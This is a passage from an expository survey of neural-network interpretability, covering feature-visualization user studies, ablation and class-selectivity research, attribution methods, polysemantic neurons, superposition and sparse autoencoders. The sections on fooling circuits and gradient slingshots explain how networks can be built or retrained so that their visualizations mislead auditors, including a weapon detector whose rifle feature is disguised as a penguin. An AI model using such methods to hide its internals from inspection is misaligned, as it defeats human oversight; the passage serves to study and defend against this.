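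In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with strongly activating photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they chose correctly 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% of the time with a photograph. Results were slightly better for units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable than for randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant.

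The synthetic images carried information about ordinary units, but photographs carried more. A defender of visualization could object that the test favours photographs. The new pictures came from the same dataset as the natural references, so a participant could match dog faces with dog faces without knowing whether the unit responds to the whole face or only the eyes. Synthetic images are supposed to help make that distinction.

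Comments of this kind from reviewers and audiences led to a second study. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covered in a plain colour. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows what the unit responds to should be able to answer by seeing which square covers that feature.

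The experiment involved 323 online workers, and each of its five conditions had 50 participants who passed every quality check. Participants in one condition saw nine synthetic images for each unit, and those in another saw nine strongly activating photographs. A third group saw a mixture, a fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and a fifth saw no reference images at all. The results for the main conditions, beside those of the earlier study, were:

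| Reference images | Which photograph activates the unit more? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | near 50% | 60% |

People were also right 66% to 67% of the time with the mixed and blurred sets. All four kinds of reference image improved on the 60% that people reached with no information about the unit, but only by six or seven points, and synthetic images had no significant advantage over the others. People presumably reached 60% by guessing that the unit would respond to whatever stood out in the photograph. A fixed rule of choosing the copy whose main object remained visible was right 63% of the time.

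Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher when they took it themselves. But people may have known more than their scores showed. All the squares had the same size and shape, so they could not always cover the relevant part neatly, and for some photographs the two copies activated the unit similarly. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two activations differed more. The study also tested only one method on one network.

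People also did badly here when the references were natural photographs. They were right about which part of a picture mattered only about two thirds of the time, compared with 92% for which picture would activate a unit. The tasks differ in difficulty, so we shouldn't read too much into the gap, but we would expect it if people had learned what correlates with a unit's firing without learning what causes it. Synthetic images were meant to show the cause, and there is no sign in these results that they did.

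### Circuits that fool the method

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a unit's visualization doesn't have to be related to its behaviour on photographs. They did this by building units for which the two are unrelated.

Their first construction, a "fooling circuit", starts with two ordinary units in Inception V1. Unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. The researchers add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the visualization process. This is an easy distinction to learn, because the process starts from noise and ends with an obviously synthetic picture, and it never passes through anything like a photograph on the way. Three more units complete the circuit, which we can write as

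$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where $k$ is a large number, say 100. On a photograph, $E$ is 1. The term $-kE$ pushes $B$ down to zero, so $A$ equals $F$ and responds to feathers. During visualization, $E$ is 0. Now $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the algorithm follows the gradient of the donut unit and draws a donut. Anyone who judged $A$ by its visualization would call it a donut detector, though it ignores donuts in every photograph that the classifier recognizes as one.

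The classifier was right on 99.49% of new images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, which let them shuffle the layer's visualizations among its units or replace visualizations with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second construction, which needs no classifier, adds units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activation exceeds the natural range. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the added units dominate the visualization. All 512 units in one layer produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

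Someone inspecting the architecture might notice the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar deception without adding any. They retrained an existing network so that, near the noise where visualization begins, the gradient points towards a picture of their choice. A second training goal kept the network's responses to real images close to the originals. The visualization algorithm follows the altered gradient through a region of input space where photographs do not occur.

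They demonstrated the danger on a CLIP-based weapon detector that they had trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. The detector contained a feature for assault rifles, and a visualization of that feature would have helped an auditor find the flaw. After the manipulation, the visualization resembled a gentoo penguin. The feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly, and the detector still recognized 98% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before. The manipulation does not always control the picture this well. When they tried to make a "wolf spider" unit in ResNet-50 display a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, the result had the dog's eyes, the spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition.

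### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Researchers who use visualization can fairly reply that ordinary networks are not built to deceive. Training on photographs does not push a network to develop a detector for synthetic images, or to make optimization that starts from noise produce a picture of a penguin. Geirhos and colleagues grant that their scenario may rarely be plausible, and present the circuit as a proof of concept. The scenario matters most to an auditor examining a network that someone else trained.

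They therefore also tested an unmodified Inception V1. In the last layer, each unit stands for a known class, such as cats. If a synthetic cat shows how the network processes real cats, it should activate roughly the same units as real cats do in the earlier layers. The researchers measured how similarly two images activate each layer, on a scale where 1 is the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat and a real cat were about as similar as those for photographs of a cat and a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

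This provides stronger evidence than the fooling circuits do about the networks researchers usually study. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because the earliest layers respond to colours and simple textures, which nobody expects a synthetic picture to reproduce. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should match. However, the test covers only units at the very end of the network. A unit in an early layer, such as a curve detector, has far less processing between it and the pixels, so its visualization has fewer ways to activate it by an unusual route.

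Could a better algorithm solve the problem? Geirhos and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give a general guarantee if it reports only where a unit's activation is highest and lowest. Two tiny neurons are enough to see why. Each has two inputs between 0 and 1, and we leave out the nonlinearity:

$$f = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1, \qquad g = x_1 - 2x_2$$

Both neurons reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of −2 at (0, 1), so a perfect visualization method would return identical results for both. But at (1, 1), $f$ is 0, nearer its maximum, and $g$ is −1, nearer its minimum. The locations of the extremes show the sign of each weight but not its size.

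The theorem gives the user everything that an ideal visualization could supply: the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and the activation at each. The user then applies any rule $D$ to predict the unit's activation on all other inputs. For every unit $f$ and every rule $D$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same general type, with exactly the same extremes, for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(x) \right| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

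A user who ignored the pictures and always guessed the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation would never be wrong by more than this. The pictures therefore add nothing that we can count on in the worst case. Changing what the user knows in advance about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about the unit | Predict its activation, exactly or roughly | Tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
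|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It only ever rises (or falls) with each input | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs | No | No |
| Its activation can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is a weighted sum with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The theorem is about guarantees, and a guarantee fails if $f'$ differs badly from the prediction on even one input, which could be a picture that no camera would ever take. The theorem doesn't imply that visualizations of trained units are usually wrong, and the 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests that many are informative. But prettier pictures or a more thorough search can't provide a guarantee, which requires information about the unit's activation elsewhere in its range, or a network whose design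 limits what its units can compute.

Photographs are the obvious source of such information. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to form ideas but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence, such as dataset examples. Olah and colleagues had already written that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Checking photographs also exposes the manipulation that Bareeva and colleagues devised. They compared the 100 test images that most activated a feature before and after retraining, and divided the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the spider unit. No penguins appeared among the rifle feature's top 100, so an auditor who looked at them would see at once that the visualization was wrong. However, Geirhos and colleagues note that an attacker can manipulate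 a unit's natural top examples too.

### Writing a text to order

Synthesis is harder with language because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts, so an algorithm can't simply follow the gradient. Older methods swap one token for another and keep the swaps that raise the activation, but they tend to produce gibberish. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, instead trained a language model to write the texts.

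The model receives a direction $v$ in the running total between another model's layers. The direction might belong to an SAE feature, or it might be one that researchers use for steering. The writer's score for a text $x$ is

$$s(v,x) = \max_{t}\ \cos\big(v,\ h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the running total at token $t$ when the other model reads the text. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers began with a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B and trained it on eight million pairs of directions and matching texts. Then they let it write freely and rewarded it for high scores, which they computed with the original, unchanged model.

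Starting from a fluent language model is like using a generative model of photographs in image synthesis, and some of the text's content may likewise come from the language model that writes it rather than from the direction. Anyone can at least check whether a text works by running it through the original model and measuring how strongly it activates the direction.

The texts do well by that standard. The best of eight texts scored 0.82 on average for directions taken from the model's activations on unseen web pages, after a correction for what all activations have in common. The best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens scored 0.57, and two token-swapping methods, tested on a smaller set, scored about 0.39 and 0.40. For 512 SAE features held out of the writer's training, eight texts were enough to make the feature fire 89% of the time, and for about 30% of features they activated it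 more strongly than anything in the corpus.

But strong activation did not lead to better descriptions. For each feature, the researchers asked a language model to write a description based on the 16 synthetic texts, out of 64, that activated the feature most strongly. A second model then used the description to predict which new passages from the corpus would activate the feature. With descriptions based on synthetic texts, it identified only 38% of the passages that did, compared with 71% with descriptions based on corpus passages. It was better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature when it used the synthetic-text descriptions, so these were accurate but too narrow, like a label based on the top few photographs.

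De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety among the synthetic texts. The training rewards the single best match, and by one measure a set of eight synthetic texts contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. Yet choosing more varied texts for the describer did not close the gap. The comparison also favours the corpus because the test passages come from the same kind of source, just as the first experiment with photographs favoured natural images. It is still the right test for finding out when a feature fires in ordinary text.

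For 6.5% of features, none of 64 synthetic texts worked. Synthesis failed more often for rare features and for features that depend on position or layout. With eight attempts, the writer failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but 0.1% of features for topics. The researchers suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature fires.

Synthetic texts did much better when the goal was to name a concept. The researchers built steering directions for 334 known concepts by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A language model then saw eight texts for each direction and chose among ten possible concepts. It chose correctly for 95.8% of the directions when it saw synthetic texts and for 61.4% when it saw the best corpus passages. A corpus passage may activate a direction only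 weakly, or may activate it while being about something else. Naming a concept requires only a clear example, even if it is narrow, whereas predicting a feature's activations across a corpus also requires knowing its less obvious cases.

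## Does a unit that fires for a class matter for recognizing it?

Many image collections have a class label for every picture. Researchers can use these labels to calculate how strongly a unit prefers one class, instead of judging it by eye from top examples or a synthetic picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a measure of this kind from neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the test pictures of each class, took the highest of these class averages, $\mu_{max}$, and compared it with the unit's mean activation on all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$:

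$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit fires for one class only.

A network that sorts pictures into ten classes might have two units like these. Unit A averages 0.02 on huskies and 0 on everything else, so its index is 0.02/0.02 = 1. Unit B averages 5 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes. Its mean over the nine classes other than its highest is 20/9, or 2.22, so its index is 2.78/7.22 = 0.38. Unit A gets the top score although it barely fires, because the index ignores the overall size of the activations. The index is low for Unit B even though the unit separates animals from vehicles perfectly. Morcos and colleagues knew that the index undervalues units with information about many classes, so they repeated their analysis with mutual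 information, which also counts such information, and got similar results.

Neither measure depends on what happens after the unit fires. In the husky network, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ have an index of 1 and $u_4$ has an index of 0, yet $u_4$ is the only unit whose removal alone does any harm.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test pictures rose. They ranked the units by this damage and by selectivity, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect on the loss. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small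 photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In ResNet-50, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Some of the negative correlation could be a side effect of depth, since units in early layers are less selective and removing them does more damage. But when the researchers looked at each layer separately, they found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship, and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers.

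Other experiments in the same study suggest that a network that has learned its task well depends little on any one unit, selective or not. The researchers trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

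Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and warned that studying these units, or the inputs that activate them most, could mislead researchers. But they tested selectivity for whole classes, and left open whether the result applies to units selective for simpler features.

### Damage to one class at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but measured the effect on each class separately. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Unit 115, in its last convolutional layer, fires for beds. Removing it lowers the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels falls by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

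The test set contains the same number of pictures for each class, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points on youth hostels lowers that average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. These two classes therefore account for about half of the seemingly negligible drop in overall accuracy.

For the same reason, the two measures can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose that removing one unit lowers accuracy by 36.5 points on a single class and has no effect on the others, while removing another lowers it by half a point on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.1 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the second unit appears five times as important. Measured by the worst-affected class, the first unit appears 73 times as important. Selective units tend to resemble the first unit, and unselective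 units the second. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduces accuracy more on the worst-affected class.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that fires for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Because each unit's largest drop is picked from 365 classes, it will be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found that the largest drops were smaller than for single units.

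The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, so selectivity carries a good deal of information about a unit's effect, though the classifier was still wrong for most units.

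Researchers have found stronger effects by removing selective units in groups. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), researchers suppressed the 10% of units in a model's vision component that were most selective for faces, and concluded that these units are necessary for the model's face perception. *Unveiling the Possible Origins of Visual Category Information in the Brain*, from the Harvard Brain Science Initiative, reports that silencing face-selective units in another vision model impaired recognition of categories that rely on facial features, much as removing the bed unit impaired recognition of youth hostels.

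Both projects compare such units with face-selective areas of the human brain. The similarity may be limited, because Dipani and Murty (2026) report in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* that category selectivity in artificial networks differs systematically from the responses in human brain scans. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dipani and Murty, along with Morcos and colleagues' study, to support the view that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance.

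A unit's preferred class can also mislead us about whether the unit helps or hurts recognition of that class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports ablations in a vision transformer that removed patterns of activation associated with a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt recognition of other classes more than recognition of that class. The patterns that represented a class most clearly seemed to hinder recognition of it. One possible explanation in the paper is that the information that drives the answer has by then moved into the running total between layers, so the remaining patterns represent the class clearly but contribute less to the answer.

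### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows how a trained network performs without a unit, but training adjusted the weights in later layers to that unit's presence. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, ablation can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. Even when removing a unit does no damage, the result is ambiguous because other units may duplicate it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained new networks while encouraging or discouraging selectivity.

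Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, called a regularizer, to the loss that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. If $\alpha$ is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and training can reduce this penalty by making units less selective. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity instead. The researchers exempted the output layer because its units have to respond selectively to particular classes.

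They trained ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on a reduced version of ImageNet:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from $\alpha = 0$ |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| 5 | higher than 0.35 | about 25% |

A moderate penalty on selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points, and the network could lose about two thirds of its selectivity before it did worse than one trained without the penalty. Even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy. A network trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve under the penalty, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two percentage points.

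The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units that was most selective. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so it had not merely moved there from single units. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the combinations hardly changed. Close to the output, the network may still need to separate the classes, even if no single unit does so.

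These results show that a network can be accurate without highly selective units. They are weaker evidence that ordinary levels of selectivity are harmful, because the penalty affects the network throughout training and might improve accuracy in some other way. They also describe whole networks rather than the function of any one unit. Although a network can learn to recognize waterfalls without a waterfall unit, the network that Zhou and colleagues studied had one and did much worse on waterfalls when it was removed.

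### Selective units early in training

Why does ordinary training produce selective units if networks can do without them? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked the selectivity index in ResNet-50 over 90 epochs, or full passes through the training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

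The researchers also removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later, though the pattern was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Random removal still did more harm in these layers at every stage. In the last group of layers, removing selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training. Zhou and colleagues' bed unit was also in a late layer, the last convolutional one.

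Ranadive and colleagues then used Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer on the early and middle layers, with a very strong penalty ($\alpha = -20$). The network was clearly less accurate when they applied the penalty from the start of training, but almost normal when they switched it on after one epoch or later. This is compatible with the earlier results, because the weaker penalty that had helped ResNet18 ($\alpha = -1$) made little difference here even when applied from the start.

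Calling the first epoch critical may be too strong. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered, but this took more than 20 further epochs. Selective units may have formed late in that case, so the recovery doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs did not help.

The researchers speculate that selectivity is useful early in training because the layers of a new network do nearly the same thing, so later layers can reuse crude class signals from earlier ones. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first few epochs than afterwards. If they are right, a selective unit in an early layer of a finished network may be left over from a stage when the network relied on it. Its preference for a class would then reflect the network's history, not how the network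 recognizes that class now.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

Researchers can run similar tests on language models, using names, topics or kinds of task instead of picture classes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten SAE features in the language model GPT-2, each of which fires when a particular name is the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a gift. The model had to predict that name rather than the subject's. Removing a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) when the feature's own name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. Removing five features together lowered the average preference across all test sentences only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. As with the bed unit, the average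 conceals an effect concentrated in a few cases. The paper calls the features "contributory rather than necessary".

All these studies began with units that fire for something and then tested whether the units mattered. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers gave each neuron $i$ a score:

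$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two problems. The second is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference $m$ for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Their product estimates how much $m$ would change if the neuron took its value from the other problem, so each neuron doesn't need a separate run.

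Selecting neurons by their firing would use only the first factor, the difference in activation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 for "keys" and 0 for "key", but a gradient of 0. It detects plurals perfectly but scores 5 × 0 = 0. A second neuron has activations of 1.2 and 1.0 and a gradient of 4, so it scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Ranking by difference in activation would put the first neuron far ahead, even though a small change in its activation would not affect the verb.

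The score is still an estimate and can miss redundant units. In the husky network, $u_1$ always scores 0, as it should. $u_2$ scores 1 if we take the gradient on a picture without a husky, but on a husky picture it also scores 0, because $u_3$ alone already brings the sum to its cap.

Han and colleagues therefore tested the estimates with real interventions. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the model on a *different* task while giving those neurons the values they would take on the other problem of the pair. Averaged over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable weights), accuracy fell as follows:

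| Domain of the task used to choose the neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing the neurons for one domain mainly damaged that domain, most clearly for language. Without their language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as well as before.

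Two features of the design may make the separation look cleaner than it is. First, some tasks within a domain are very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these", so it is not surprising that neurons chosen for one matter for the others. Second, the two versions of a social problem usually have much the same grammar, so swapping values between them may barely change the neurons that process grammar, even if the model needs those neurons to read the problem. Swapping can't fully explain the separation, though, because the researchers found similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their averages.

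The result is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found about selectivity. They removed single units and tested whether firing predicted damage, whereas Han and colleagues removed more than a thousand neurons, chosen because removing them was likely to impair performance. The result also doesn't show that the language neurons fire only for language. They might be just as active during an arithmetic problem but make little difference to the answer. Han and colleagues mention an earlier study that chose neurons by how they fire and found that they mattered for language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning, however, and which neurons count as most language-selective depends on the ranking method.

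*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) directly compared the two ways of choosing features, using SAE features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method selected 39 features for this kind of task because their activations correlated with the model's output. Removing the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

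Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their overall results agree with it. Among features whose removal had any effect, a gradient-based estimate correctly predicted whether the model's preference for the answer would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A prediction based on the correlation between a feature's activation and the output was right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the method looked only at the last token of the prompt and so predicted no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens. Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation.

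Recording more activations and outputs would not generally solve the problem. An intervention may change activations, on average, in a way that is not a combination of the differences between recorded prompts. Guo and colleagues prove that in this case the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless we restrict how the rest of the network may respond. A gradient avoids this difficulty because it is computed from the network's own weights, though it predicts the effect of a small change more reliably than that of a large one.

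## What if one unit responds to several unrelated things?

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, whereas a label such as "bed unit" assumes that the unit responds mainly to one kind of input. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception V1 that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit in the vision model DINOv2 that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

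Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a similar neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. It activates when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", though an automatic description of when it activates does not mention John. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs can therefore have a single causal function.

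Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised a more general doubt about neurons in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They looked at the pictures that most strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers, and at those that scored highest on random mixtures of neurons. The pictures for the random mixtures seemed to share themes just as clearly. They concluded that meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. They judged the pictures by eye, but Bolukbasi and colleagues later got much the same result in their blind test of BERT.

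### Three features in two neurons

Many researchers explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) breaks this idea into two hypotheses. One is that a network represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. The other is that it stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

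The smallest example has three features and two neurons. Suppose that a network must keep track of whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a violin. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_{\text{car}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_{\text{violin}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is that of neuron 2. (Activations can be negative here, as they can in many current language models.) If a picture contains several of these things, their directions add up. To find out whether feature $i$ is present, a later layer multiplies the activations $h$ by that feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

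$$r_i = \max(0,\ d_i \cdot h)$$

| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Totals for cat, car, violin | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| violin | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The values of −0.5 in the first three rows are interference, the effect of one feature on the reading of another. When only one feature is present, replacing negative totals with zero removes the interference. When a cat and a car appear together, each halves the other's reading, and when all three features appear, all three readings fall to zero.

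How well this arrangement works depends on how often the features occur together. If each one appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 99% of the pictures with any of them contain exactly one, and the network reads those perfectly. If each one appears independently in half of all pictures, half of all pictures contain two or three, and the readings are often wrong. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are usually absent.

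No single label fits either neuron. Neuron 1 has an activation of −0.5 for every car and every violin, although all of its top-activating examples contain cats and a researcher would probably call it the cat neuron. The network uses these values. For a car, neuron 1 supplies 0.25 of the total of 1, and neuron 2 supplies the other 0.75. Neuron 2 responds equally strongly to cars and violins, in opposite directions, even though its strongest examples make it look like a car neuron.

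Ablation affects several features too. The table shows the final readings when we set one neuron to zero:

| Neuron set to zero | Cat picture | Car picture | Violin picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | cat 1 | car 1 | violin 1 |
| neuron 1 | nothing | car 0.75 | violin 0.75 |
| neuron 2 | cat 1 | car 0.25, violin 0.25 | car 0.25, violin 0.25 |

Removing neuron 1 makes the network miss cats and weakens its readings for cars and violins, while removing neuron 2 leaves it unable to tell cars from violins. An experimenter who removed neuron 1 and tested only pictures of cats would take the result as confirming the label "cat neuron" and miss the weaker readings for cars and violins.

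### Mixed responses without superposition

Polysemanticity describes what a unit responds to, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. Two neurons can be polysemantic even when they store just two features. Suppose the direction for cats is (0.71, 0.71) and the direction for cars is (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 then responds equally to both. The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers both exactly. Training puts some pressure on features to line up with neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but that pressure may be weak if the features rarely occur together.

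Some calculations also call for mixtures. To multiply two numbers, a network can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

with some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. A neuron that responds to the sum fires when either number is large. Someone who varied one number at a time might conclude that it has two unrelated triggers, although "the sum" describes it completely.

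In other cases, the inputs are related in a way that isn't obvious from the finished network. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a language-model neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. If most polysemantic neurons are like this one, researchers need to describe them better. But if superposition is the cause, even the best description of a single neuron will be a list of unrelated things, so it makes sense to look for different units.

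### Learning a new set of units

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions that a network uses for its features. It learns them from a large collection of the network's activations, without labels. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the autoencoder receives the activations $x$ and computes a value for each feature $i$. It then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$:

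$$f_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $w_i$, $b_i$, $c$ and $d_i$ to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activation, so training favors describing each input with a few of the many features. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

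This can work in the two-neuron example because nearly all the activations lie along three directions. If the autoencoder has a feature for each direction, it can represent a picture of a car with one feature, and the penalty is 1 (leaving out $\lambda$). If its features point along the two neurons' axes instead, it needs both, with values of 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty is 1.37. Training therefore favours the three directions that the network uses.

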